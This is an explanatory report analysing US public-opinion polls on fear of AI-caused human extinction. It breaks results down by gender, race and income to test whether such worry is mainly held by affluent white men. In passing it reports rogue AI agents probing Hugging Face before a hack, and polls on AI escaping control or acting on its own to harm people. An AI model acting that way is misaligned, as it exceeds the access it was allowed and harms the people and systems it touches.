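# Who worries that AI could cause human extinction: public opinion by gender, race and income

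## What does the claim about affluent white men say, and which part can a poll test?

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems more capable than people escape human control and kill everyone, or nearly everyone. Computer scientists and philosophers have debated it for decades. It became front-page news in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing this risk should be a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, signed it. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, the philosopher and journalist Émile P. Torres (2023) replied that such leading figures do not really care what happens to actual human beings.

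That reply is part of a broader, older charge, referred to here as the privilege claim, that fear of extinction from AI is mainly a preoccupation of affluent white men. The claim matters beyond the experts' dispute because it gives legislators who believe it some reason to treat extinction as a niche concern. Opinion polls can test part of it, because pollsters, most of them in the United States, have asked the public whether AI could end humanity or threaten its survival and have published the answers by gender, race and sometimes income.

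Questions of that kind (extinction questions) should be kept separate from general AI questions, which ask about AI's overall effect or how people feel about it. In the Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked 5,023 adults how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel, and 50% were more concerned than excited. Possibly few of them were thinking of extinction. Among respondents who rated AI's risks to society as high, the most common reason was that AI weakens human skills and connections, while 17% mentioned people's ability to control it.

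### Four readings of the claim

The best-known version comes from Kate Crawford, a scholar of technology then at Microsoft Research. In June 2016 the New York Times published her opinion article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. In a passage that the blog Boing Boing quotes, she wrote that "the loudest voices debating the potential dangers of superintelligence are affluent white men". For them, she added, the biggest threat is perhaps a machine that preys on humanity as an apex predator, whereas people who already face bias have threats enough in the present. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across the board.)

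Crawford's sentence is narrower than the privilege claim. She was writing about the loudest voices in a debate, not the general public, and she included a "perhaps". In her own tweet about the article, which the account pennmkse reposted, she narrowed the frightened group further, to "billionaires". No ordinary survey contains a usable number of billionaires, and no survey of the public samples people by how loud they are. Polls therefore cannot test Crawford's sentence as she wrote it, but they can test whether the same pattern holds in the general public. That question involves at least four different claims.

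One reading of the claim, the worry reading, is that affluent white men are more likely than other people to worry about extinction. A poll can test this if it asks about extinction and has a crosstab, a table that splits the answers by group.

The majority reading is that affluent white men make up most of the people who worry. Whether this is true depends on the size of the group as well as how likely its members are to worry. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a US think tank that favours regulation of advanced AI, polled likely voters in June 2026. In AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), white people make up 71% of the sample after adjustment to match the electorate, and 49% of those white people are men, so white men are about 35% of the whole. If the richest third of white men count as affluent, the group is about 12% of the sample. Even if its members were twice as likely to worry as everybody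 else, they would make up only about a fifth of the people who worry. To make up half, they would have to be more than seven times as likely to worry as other people.

The topline, the result for the whole sample, can therefore disprove the majority reading without any crosstab. If more than about 24% of the public worries, a group that makes up 12% of the public cannot be most of the worried, even if every member worries. For white men of all incomes, the topline would have to pass 70% for the same argument to work. If "mostly" only means "more than their share of the population", the majority reading means the same as the worry reading.

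The leadership reading is about the people who founded, fund and run the field that studies the risk. It is probably closest to what the critics care about. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, summarises a paper by Gebru and Torres. TESCREAL is an acronym for a family of ideologies that includes transhumanism and effective altruism. Gebru and Torres trace the thinking behind much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They argue that racism, sexism and other attitudes of that tradition remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of safety to evade accountability.

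The evidence for or against that argument is in biographies, budgets and staff lists. A poll of a few thousand adults will include almost nobody who runs an AI safety organisation. Such a poll can't test claims about motive either. HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023) prints an edited version of what Torres wrote on Twitter on the day of the 2023 statement: "Extinction would directly affect the elite, which is why they care about mitigating risks." This is a claim about why particular people signed the statement, and it could be true even if every group in the public worried equally.

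The priority reading is that privileged people rank extinction above the harms that AI already does. Crawford opens her article by calling the hand-wringing over a machine takeover "a distraction" from sexism and racism in systems already in use. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, told Slate that the existential arguments imply a risk is big enough to care about only once it threatens "the people who are most privileged now" (quoted by the blogger Doug Belshaw in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*). Flux (2023) similarly complained that press coverage turns readers towards a hypothetical apocalypse and away from present oppression. Torres grants that marginalised groups would lose along with the rest if AGI killed everyone, but argues that they also lose if money goes into preventing a hypothetical disaster while their present troubles are still ignored.

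Testing the priority reading requires a question in which respondents choose between harms or rank them. An ordinary question about extinction cannot test it, because someone who is "very concerned" about extinction may be even more concerned about losing a job to software, and someone only slightly worried about either may still put extinction first.

| Reading | What would support it | What would count against it |
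|---|---|---|
| Worry: affluent white men worry more | Higher worry on extinction questions among white, male and richer respondents, by more than sampling chance explains, in several polls | Equal or lower worry in those groups, in samples large enough to reveal a gap |
| Majority: they are most of the worried | A low topline, with affluent white men more than half of those who worry | A topline above roughly a quarter of the public |
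| Priority: they rank extinction above present harms | Privileged groups choose extinction over present harms and other groups choose the reverse | The same order in every group, or extinction higher among the less privileged |
| Leadership: they founded, fund and lead the field | Nothing in a public poll | Nothing in a public poll |

A small poll can miss a real gap, so finding none doesn't show that the groups agree. Most crosstabs also split the sample by one trait at a time, so they compare men with women and white people with Black people, but not affluent white men with everybody else. If men, white people and the rich each turned out less worried than others, that would be strong evidence against the worry reading but not proof, because affluent white men could in principle still be more worried than everybody else.

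Risk research has found that white men on average rate many hazards as less risky than other groups do, a pattern known as the white male effect. This gives some reason to expect the opposite of the claim. Which groups worry most about extinction from AI is, however, poor evidence of whether AI could cause it.

### Who answers a poll, and how much each answer counts

The crosstabs depend on who is in the sample. Kennedy and colleagues used a probability sample, in which people are drawn at random and nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Pew builds its standing panel by mailing invitations to randomly selected residential addresses and asking the adult with the next birthday in each household to take part. For the 2025 survey, it approached 5,737 panel members and 5,023 (88%) responded. The cumulative response rate was 3%, because it also accounts for everyone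 who ignored the first letter, declined to join or later dropped out.

Members of an opt-in panel volunteer to take surveys, usually online and for small rewards, and the pollster matches or weights a sample of them to the population. This is quicker and far cheaper than recruiting a panel at random. AIPI surveyed 1,007 likely voters over two days through web panels, which are normally opt-in. It also sampled a narrower population than Pew did, since a good part of the adult population are not likely voters. After weighting, 95% of AIPI's respondents said they had voted in 2024.

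Neither kind of sample matches the country's population on its own, so pollsters weight the responses. They compare the people who answered with known population figures, then count each respondent from an under-represented group as more than one person and each respondent from an over-represented group as less than one. AIPI weighted by gender, race, education, 2024 vote, age and whether respondents passed attention checks. Black respondents were 18% of the people who answered but 11% of the weighted sample, so each counted as about 0.6 of a person on average. Hispanic respondents went from 5% to 11%, so each counted as about two people on average. Income is not on AIPI's list of weights, and its tables don't break results down by income, so the poll can't test the "affluent" part of the privilege claim.

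Weighting corrects a sample only for the traits included in the weights. If people who join web panels are more comfortable with technology than their neighbours of the same age, race and schooling, weighting by those three traits won't remove the difference, which could affect answers about AI. Pew's weights include frequency of internet use, as well as religion, party and several other traits. Even so, Kennedy and colleagues warn that question wording and the practical difficulties of a survey can bias results in ways the margin of error doesn't cover.

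### The margin of error for a subgroup

The margin of error is the range around a poll figure that reflects sampling chance, usually at 95% confidence. If a pollster repeated the same poll many times with fresh random samples, about 95% of the results would fall within the margin of the true figure. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give a certain answer, the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It is widest when p is one half, at 0.98/√n, and pollsters usually quote this value. For an answer that 10% of people give, the margin is 0.6 times as large.

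Weighting widens it. When some people count double and others count for half, the result leans on fewer people than the headline number suggests. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance of an estimate, and since the margin goes with the square root of the variance:

margin = 0.98 / √n × √(design effect)

Pollsters often publish a margin of error for the full sample but not for the groups that matter here. Kennedy and colleagues give margins by gender, age and education, but provide those for other groups, including race and income, only on request. A reader can estimate the missing margins by working backwards from the full sample. A simple random sample of 1,007 people, the size of AIPI's poll, would have a margin of 0.98/√1,007, or 3.1 percentage points. AIPI's stated margin is 4.2 points. If weighting accounts for the difference, the design effect is (4.2/3.1)²,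 or about 1.85 if the 3.1 is left unrounded. The poll is then about as precise as a simple random sample of 540 people.

With 1.36 in hand, the formula gives a margin for each column of the crosstab:

| Group in the AIPI poll | Respondents | Approximate margin |
|---|---|---|
| White | 702 | ±5 points |
| Women | 533 | ±6 points |
| Men | 474 | ±6 points |
| Black | 185 | ±10 points |
| Asian or other | 65 | ±17 points |
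| Hispanic | 55 | ±18 points |

A figure of 50% among the Hispanic respondents is compatible with anything from about 32% to 68% among Hispanic likely voters. The estimate for affluent white men would be only a little more precise. If half of the 702 white respondents are men and a third of those men are affluent, the group has 117 people and a margin of error of about 12 points.

Some pollsters state a margin of error that ignores weighting. The formula then gives a √(design effect) of 1, which makes every subgroup margin too narrow.

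### The margin on a difference between two groups

Testing the worry reading means comparing groups, and a difference between two uncertain figures is less certain than either. For two groups that do not overlap, such as men and women, the margins combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

margin of the difference = √(margin₁² + margin₂²)

In the AIPI poll, the margin of error for the difference between white and Black respondents is √(5² + 10²), or about 11 points. It is about 19 points for white and Hispanic respondents, and a little over 8 for men and women. In that poll, 85% of white respondents and 79% of Black respondents agree that losing control of AI is a serious risk for Congress to address, a six-point gap that could easily be chance. (Margins are narrower for percentages this far from 50%, but even the adjusted margin of about 9 points is larger than the gap.) Pew's larger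 sample has much smaller margins, with published figures of 2.4 points for men and 2.1 for women, which give 3.2 for the difference.

People often check instead whether the two ranges overlap, but that test is too strict. With margins of about 6 points each, the ranges for men and women in the AIPI poll would overlap until the gap reached 12 points, even though a gap of 9 is already more than chance would usually produce.

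Using one design effect for every group is an approximation, because weights vary more in some columns than in others. Pew's published figures imply a √(design effect) of about 1.16 for the full sample, 1.19 for men and 1.10 for women, so using the full-sample value for men and women would miss their true margins by only about a tenth of a point. AIPI's weights are more uneven, so the error may be larger. Part of its design effect comes from counting Hispanic respondents double and Black respondents at 0.6, which affects the topline but largely cancels out inside a single racial column. On the numbers above, race weights alone would produce a design effect of only about 1.09, compared with 1.85 in all. A bigger problem is that in a column of 55 people, a few respondents with heavy weights can change the result by themselves, so ±18 is a rough figure and could be too small.

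Polls that ask more questions also produce more gaps by chance. AIPI's crosstabs cover more than 30 questions. Even if men and women thought alike on all of them, one or two of the gaps would probably exceed the margin of error. A modest gap that different pollsters find repeatedly is therefore better evidence than a wide gap that appears once.

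## How many people worry about extinction from AI, and how much depends on the question?

Between 16% and 73% of Americans give an answer that could count as worry about extinction from AI, depending on the question. The higher figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September 2026, in which 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The lower figure comes from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In August 2025, YouGov, which polls a large opt-in panel, asked people to pick up to three of the likeliest causes of human extinction from a list, and 16% picked robots or AI. There was a year of alarming news between the two polls, but the questions are so different that the figures would probably have been far apart even on the same day.

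The closest thing to a trend comes from a question YouGov has asked Americans several times. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. A survey that YouGov designed in response to criticism and ran a few days later also found 46%. The figure was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% for the same phrase in a survey from the end of 2024. The figure was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June (YouGov, 2025).

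Worry therefore fell after the spring of 2023 and then seems to have partly recovered, though the rise is less certain than the fall. The June 2025 survey has a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March survey's margin was similar, the margin on the change is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, so the six-point rise is only just larger than chance would usually produce.

Other pollsters have asked about probability or risk instead. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News that asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of registered voters for the magazine The Argument. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) covers a poll by Politico and the London firm Public First, which offered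 a scale of risk from none to "almost certain". The newest poll, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, used a probability-based panel, and its results appear in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH). Early in 2026, YouGov also asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI.

Phrases in quotation marks below are the pollsters' own wording, and the rest follows their descriptions or those in the press.

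| Fieldwork | Pollster and sample (US) | Question | Topline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov, 20,810 adults | How concerned, "if at all", about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% (19% very, 27% somewhat) |
| 7–11 April 2023 | YouGov, 1,000 adult citizens | Almost the same, after a question on likelihood | 46% (18% very, 28% somewhat) |
| 20 November 2023 | YouGov, 1,989 adults | Same wording as 3 April | 43% (18% very, 25% somewhat) |
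| 27 November–3 December 2024 | Survey in MarketingProfs, 1,110 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| March 2025 | YouGov, US public | Concern about AI ending the human race | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | YouGov, 1,112 adult citizens | Same as March | 43% (16% very, 27% somewhat) |
| 14–16 August 2025 | YouGov, 1,128 adult citizens | Up to three causes "most likely to cause human extinction", from a list | 16% chose robots or AI |
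| October 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo News, 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| 18 February–1 March 2026 | YouGov, 2,177 adult citizens | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument, 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico and Public First, 2,064 adults | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
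| Released 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll, adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% (38% very, 35% somewhat) |
| 9–13 October 2026 | ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, 2,545 adults | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, among other AI risks | 33% high risk |

These overall figures are enough to reject most versions of the claim that the majority of worried people are affluent white men. Affluent white men are about 12% of likely voters, so they cannot be a majority of the worried if more than about 24% of the public worries. Every result for YouGov's repeated question is well above that threshold. The ABC poll's 33% is also above it, and The Argument's 27% is slightly above it. Only the strictest measures fall below it, with 17% calling the destruction of humanity almost certain and 16% choosing AI from YouGov's list. For affluent white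 men to be most of that 16%, about two-thirds of them would have had to choose AI, in a survey where 16% of all men did. For white men of all incomes, the threshold is 70%, and only Quinnipiac's 73% exceeds it, on a very mildly worded question.

### YouGov's two polls of April 2023

The survey of 3 April had three questions, the last about extinction. YouGov first asked how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence. It then asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for one because of "profound risks to society and humanity". Reading that might have made respondents more likely to express concern about the end of the human race.

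After feedback on social media and from journalists, YouGov changed the questionnaire for its survey of 7–11 April. It dropped the question about AI's intelligence and asked about the pause after the questions on extinction. The survey first asked how likely humanity was to end from any cause within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and how concerned people were about it. It then listed AI as one of nine possible causes. YouGov also added a screening step. It asked how likely AI was to end the human race, and did not ask the one in ten people who answered "impossible" how concerned they were about it.

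Concern stayed at 46%. Conjointly, another survey company, asked the same question and got similar results.

The figure doesn't seem to depend on the open letter. But YouGov changed several things at once, and their effects could have cancelled out. Leaving out the letter may have lowered concern, while opening with several questions about the end of humanity may have raised it. The screen probably had the least effect, since few people who think an event is impossible would have said they were concerned about it. The survey had 1,000 respondents and a stated margin of error of about 3 points, so it could also have missed a small shift.

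AI ranked fifth of the nine causes by concern. Nuclear weapons and world war each concerned 66% of people, a pandemic 53% and climate change 52%. An act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%) ranked below AI.

YouGov used the same survey to test the wording of the pause question by randomly giving each respondent one of three versions. When the question asked only whether people supported or opposed a six-month pause, 57% supported it and 22% opposed it. With the original text about the technology leaders, 61% supported it and 19% opposed it. A third version added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened highly beneficial research, and 60% supported the pause and 20% opposed it. YouGov concluded that the wording seemed to have little effect, at least among the versions it tried.

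The test would have detected a large effect of wording but could easily have missed one of 5 points. If the three groups were about equal, each had about 333 people and a margin of error of over 5 points before weighting, so the margin on a difference between two groups was nearly 8 points. The original text had 69% support on 3 April, 8 points more than the identical text a few days later. YouGov notes that the earlier survey came shortly after the letter. The question's place in the survey had also changed, so the timing and the surrounding questions may have mattered more than the wording.

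### How likely, or how bad?

YouGov's repeated question asks how concerned people are. They may be concerned because they think AI will probably end the human race, or because that would be so terrible that even a small chance of it worries them. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sensibly answer "very concerned", while someone who puts it at 30% but tries not to think about it could answer "not very".

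Asking people how likely extinction is removes some of that ambiguity. The April 2023 survey asked about both concern and likelihood, and the answers differed most for an act of God. While 62% of people thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, only 42% were concerned about it. Perhaps some believers expect such an end and don't dread it. For AI the two figures were close, at 44% for likelihood and 46% for concern, but AI ranked fifth by concern and seventh by likelihood, where it was ahead of only infertility and aliens.

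Similar overall percentages on two questions also don't mean that the same people gave both answers. One group could be more concerned about extinction than another without thinking it more likely, so a gap between women and men on a question about concern may not appear on a question about likelihood.

Polls that ask whether AI is "likely" to end humanity also get different results. In the Yahoo News poll, 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. In The Argument's poll, about eight months later, 27% thought extinction was likely. Part of the difference may be because the 53% includes people who answered "somewhat likely", which lets in those with mild suspicions. The Argument also sampled registered voters, not all adults. Neither factor obviously explains a 26-point gap, and if worry were simply rising over time, the later poll would be expected to have the higher figure.

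The polls also differ in how strong a claim respondents are agreeing to. YouGov's wording is that AI *will cause* the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac's is that it *could potentially threaten* human survival. People who think extinction is very unlikely can still agree with Quinnipiac's statement, and a threat to survival may fall short of killing everyone. People may also have been thinking of human misuse. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so.

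Answers also depend on the time frame. In April 2023, 18% of people thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, and 51% thought so when the period was a thousand years. The published wording of the questions about AI sets no time limit, so of two people who answer "likely", one may be thinking of 2035 and the other of the year 3000.

### Lists, forced choices and "not sure"

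People express more concern about extinction when a question names a cause than when it asks about extinction in general. Early in the survey of 7–11 April 2023, before any cause had come up, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. A larger share were concerned about AI causing it, and 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end the human race should also be concerned that the human race will end. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes it.

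The gap is larger still when the nine causes are taken together. Of all respondents, 83% were at least somewhat concerned about one or more of them, compared with 43% on the general question. Naming a cause may raise concern partly because it brings vivid pictures to mind. Respondents may also have in mind harms that fall short of extinction. A nuclear war that killed 50 million people would not end the human race, but fear of it could still lead someone to tick "very concerned". Worry about jobs or fake videos could inflate the figure for AI in the same way.

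The 2026 question about "a technology" fits this pattern. Nuclear weapons and AI are both technologies, so concern about "a technology" should be at least as high as concern about either one, but it was 41%.

A long list of yes-or-no worries also makes it easy for people to say yes. One in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, and a quarter were at least somewhat concerned about aliens. A quarter of American citizens are unlikely to worry about an alien invasion in any ordinary sense. Some "somewhat concerned" answers, including some of the 46% for AI, probably reflect only a willingness to go along with the question.

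A forced choice removes most of them, because respondents have to leave something out. The effect is visible when YouGov's April 2023 results stand beside its August 2025 question on the likeliest causes:

| Cause | Concerned, April 2023 | At least somewhat likely, April 2023 | Among up to three likeliest, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 70% | 55% |
| Climate change | 52% | – | 34% |
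| Pandemic | 53% | – | 26% |
| Asteroid | 37% | – | 22% |
| AI (with robots in 2025) | 46% | 44% | 16% |
| Act of God or religious apocalypse | 42% | 62% | 12% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% | 2% |

In the forced-choice survey, almost no one chooses aliens, the share choosing AI falls by about two-thirds, and nuclear war keeps most of its share. The gap of more than two years between the surveys is not the main reason for AI's fall. In June 2025, seven weeks before the forced-choice survey, 43% of a similar YouGov sample were concerned about AI ending the human race.

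The 16% leaves out anyone who thinks AI is quite likely to end humanity but considers nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic likelier. The limit of three choices doesn't fully explain the low figure, though. The percentages for all the causes add up to 208, and 10% of respondents answered "don't know", so those who made a choice picked about 2.3 causes each. Many people could have added AI to their choices but didn't. The two results are compatible if a large share of the public finds extinction from AI worrying but a much smaller share considers AI one of the likeliest causes of human extinction.

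Polls also differ in how easily people can avoid giving an answer. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none, and a Russian report, *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* (72news.ru), splits that figure into 15% and 7%. The remaining 15% or so did not place themselves on the scale. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 2% did not choose one of the four levels of concern. Among people who did choose a level, 74% were worried in both polls (63/85 in Politico's and 73/98 in Quinnipiac's). The match is partly luck, since one question is about risk and the other about concern, but it shows that a ten-point gap between two polls can come from the people who have no opinion.

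The choice of cut-off matters even more. The headline figures for worry in the Politico and Quinnipiac polls include the middle answers ("moderate" and "somewhat"). Counting only the stronger answers gives 37% in the Politico poll and 38% in Quinnipiac's, close to the 33% who told ABC's pollsters the risk of extinction was high. The three autumn polls therefore agree much more closely than their headlines do. Somewhat more than a third of American adults took the danger very seriously, and perhaps another third took it seriously to some degree.

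The ABC question may have drawn a slightly lower figure because it came in a list of AI's risks. Respondents could compare extinction with other risks they had rated, such as hacking of secure computer systems (73% rated it high risk) or the loss of many jobs (65%).

### Why a general AI question cannot stand in

Pollsters ask general questions about AI far more often than questions about extinction, but answers to the general questions can't fill gaps in the extinction data. In the ABC poll, 57% said that AI was bad for society and 33% saw a high risk of extinction. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 73% were concerned about human survival. The general question gave the higher figure in the ABC poll but the lower one in Quinnipiac's, so no fixed adjustment can convert one kind of answer into the other.

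People who answer a general question about AI are often thinking of something other than extinction. In Britain in 2023, with a government summit on AI safety in the news, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that when AI came up, 18% of people thought first of risks to humanity's survival, while half thought first of everyday life, such as jobs and society. In October 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. A truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He could give the same answer to that poll as someone who expects human extinction.

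Some survey questions are about harms short of extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This question is about loss of control, but an AI acting on its own could harm a great many people without threatening the species.

The order of the groups can also reverse depending on the question, which is a larger problem for testing the privilege claim. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. That year, according to Gallup (2026), 30% of adults under 30 thought that AI does more harm than good, compared with 40% of all adults. Anyone who used Gallup's question to measure worry about extinction would therefore have got the age pattern backwards, and the same could happen with gender, race or income.

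Wording also affects answers to general questions about AI, so someone arguing that Americans dislike it could cite 39%, 55% or 80% from 2026 polls. In Gallup's poll, 39% said AI does more harm than good. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports 55% from a Quinnipiac poll that March. Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives, but the figures probably differ mainly because Gallup's respondents could say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, as 52% did. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 80% in the same Quinnipiac poll were very or somewhat concerned about AI.

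### The polls of autumn 2026

Part of the apparent rise from 43% in June 2025 to 73% in September 2026 may be real. Politico's interviews began on 13 September, after days of warnings about AI. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later, as SmarterArticles recounts, a former colleague publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for the leading companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. The Express Tribune was also covering rogue OpenAI agents that had probed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, before a major hack. Quinnipiac introduced its own results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents".

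In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought the AI leaders who warned of human deaths were sincere, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

However, the questions changed along with the news. YouGov's figures from the summer of 2025 show how much the question alone can affect the result: 43% were concerned in June, and 16% chose AI from the list in August. That 27-point difference is almost as large as the apparent rise of 30 points from June 2025 to September 2026. Politico's result is also hard to compare with earlier polls, since none of them used its scale of risk.

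To separate the two causes, pollsters have to repeat old questions word for word. Quinnipiac repeated a general question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the share expecting more harm barely changed, from 55% in March 2026 to 53% in September. The warnings don't seem to have made people more negative about AI in daily life, but they could still have made people more afraid of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports rising concern in a survey of 18–21 September, but that concern was also about AI's risks in general.

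YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, is the best comparison for extinction itself. Concern had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, but had gone from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If conservatives are a third of adults and everyone else moved as far as liberals did, overall concern would have risen from 46% in April 2023 to about 58%, which is a rough upper limit. Quinnipiac's figure is 15 points higher, and the difference would have to come from its milder wording, its answer options, its sample, or news that broke after YouGov's interviews.

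## Are women less worried than men about extinction from AI?

Women seem to be about as worried as men about extinction from AI. In March 2025, 37% of women and 36% of men told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. If the privilege claim held in the general public, men would be more worried. The near-tie is also surprising given other AI polls, in which American women are usually about ten points more negative than men on general AI questions.

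### Men's and women's answers about extinction

Two YouGov surveys from 2025 allow a direct comparison. In March, YouGov asked people about their concern, and in August it asked people to choose from a list of causes.

YouGov doesn't publish margins for men and women, but it does give the standard deviation of its weights, a measure of how much they vary. When the average weight is one,

design effect ≈ 1 + (standard deviation of the weights)²

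In March the survey weights had a standard deviation of 0.921, so the design effect was about 1.85, and its square root, 1.36, is the factor by which weighting widens the margins of error. The margin is 4.0 points for the full sample of 1,132 people, which matches YouGov's own figure. It is 5.6 points for the 529 men who answered the extinction question and 5.2 points for the 601 women, so the margin on the difference between men and women is 7.6 points.

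| Survey and answer | Men | Women | Women minus men | Margin on the difference | Not sure or don't know (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March 2025: very or somewhat concerned | 36% | 37% | +1 | ±7.6 | 12%, 18% |
| Same question: very concerned | 14% | 14% | 0 | ±5.5 | 12%, 18% |
| Same question: not very or not at all concerned | 52% | 45% | −7 | ±7.9 | 12%, 18% |
| YouGov, August 2025: chose robots or AI from a list | 16% | 17% | +1 | ±5.7 | 9%, 11% |

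All of these gaps are within the range that chance would usually produce. But based on the March figures, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from men being about 7 points more worried to women being about 9 points more worried.

A large gap is much harder to reconcile with the data. If men had been twice as likely as women to say they were concerned, the overall figure of 37% would imply that about 49% of men and 25% of women said so. That 24-point gap is far outside the margin of error.

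The near-tie between women and men is another problem for the privilege claim, if the claim means that most concerned people are affluent white men. Women are slightly more than half of American adults, so on the March figures they were also about half of the people who were concerned. Men of every race and income made up the other half, so affluent white men could be a majority of the concerned only if nearly all the concerned men were affluent and white.

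In the August survey, 27% of men and 17% of women included a meteor or asteroid among their choices of what might cause extinction, a gap of 10 points with a margin of error of 6.4. Men were also slightly more likely to choose nuclear war (57% against 52%), but that gap is within its margin of error. The survey could therefore detect a ten-point difference, but it could have missed a smaller one on AI. Because so few people chose AI, even a small gap in percentage points could be a large relative difference. Men could have been about a third more likely than women to choose it without the survey detecting this.

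YouGov (2023) had a much larger sample of 20,810 respondents, so its margin of error on the difference between men and women was under 2 points, assuming the weights were about as uneven as in March 2025. Read by eye, without statistical tests, the crosstab showed no meaningful difference by gender. A reader could dismiss a gap of 2 or 3 points that way, but probably not one of 10.

Other polls help less because their headline results combine men and women. YouGov (2025) reports that 43% were concerned in June 2025 but does not break that figure down by gender. The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters should be large enough to detect a gap of about 4 points, but Jain notes that the magazine gives its full crosstabs only to paying subscribers.

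Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) asked 1,509 adults how concerned they were about "AI dominating humans". It reports that 69% were concerned, again without a split by gender. Even a split would be an imperfect test, because people could survive domination by AI, so the question isn't strictly about extinction. The scale also leans towards concern, because respondents who were only faintly uneasy had no "not very" option between "somewhat" and "not at all" concerned. The share who were "extremely" or "very" concerned was 41%.

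In the September 2026 survey by Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of adults were concerned, which means that at least 47% of women were. Men are about 49% of adults, so even if all of them were concerned, the other 24 points would have had to come from women. The real figure for women is presumably much higher, since a quarter of adults said they weren't concerned and some of those were surely men.

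### What happens to the people who are not sure

In March 2025, almost identical shares of men and women said they were concerned, but their other answers differed. Men were more likely to say they were "not very concerned" (32% against 22%), a gap that exceeds its margin of error of 7.0 points. Women were more likely to say they were not sure (18% against 12%). That six-point gap is only just above its margin of 5.6, and because YouGov rounds its percentages, the unrounded gap could be below it.

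Among people who took a position, 41% of men (36 out of every 88) and 45% of women (37 out of every 82) were concerned. Leaving out those who were not sure widens the gap from 1 point to 4, in the opposite direction from the privilege claim. But it also leaves fewer people in each group, which raises the margin of error on the difference to about 8.5 points, so the gap could still easily be due to chance.

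This calculation treats unsure women as if they would have split like other women, and unsure men like other men. There is no particular reason to think so. Someone may tick "not sure" because the question is new to them, or because they have thought about it a lot and consider the answer unknowable.

If every unsure woman were actually worried and no unsure man were, 55% of women and 36% of men would be worried, a gap of 19 points. In the opposite case, 48% of men and 37% of women would be worried, a gap of 11 points. Both extremes are very unlikely, but with this many people undecided, a difference of a point or two in either direction in the published figures means very little.

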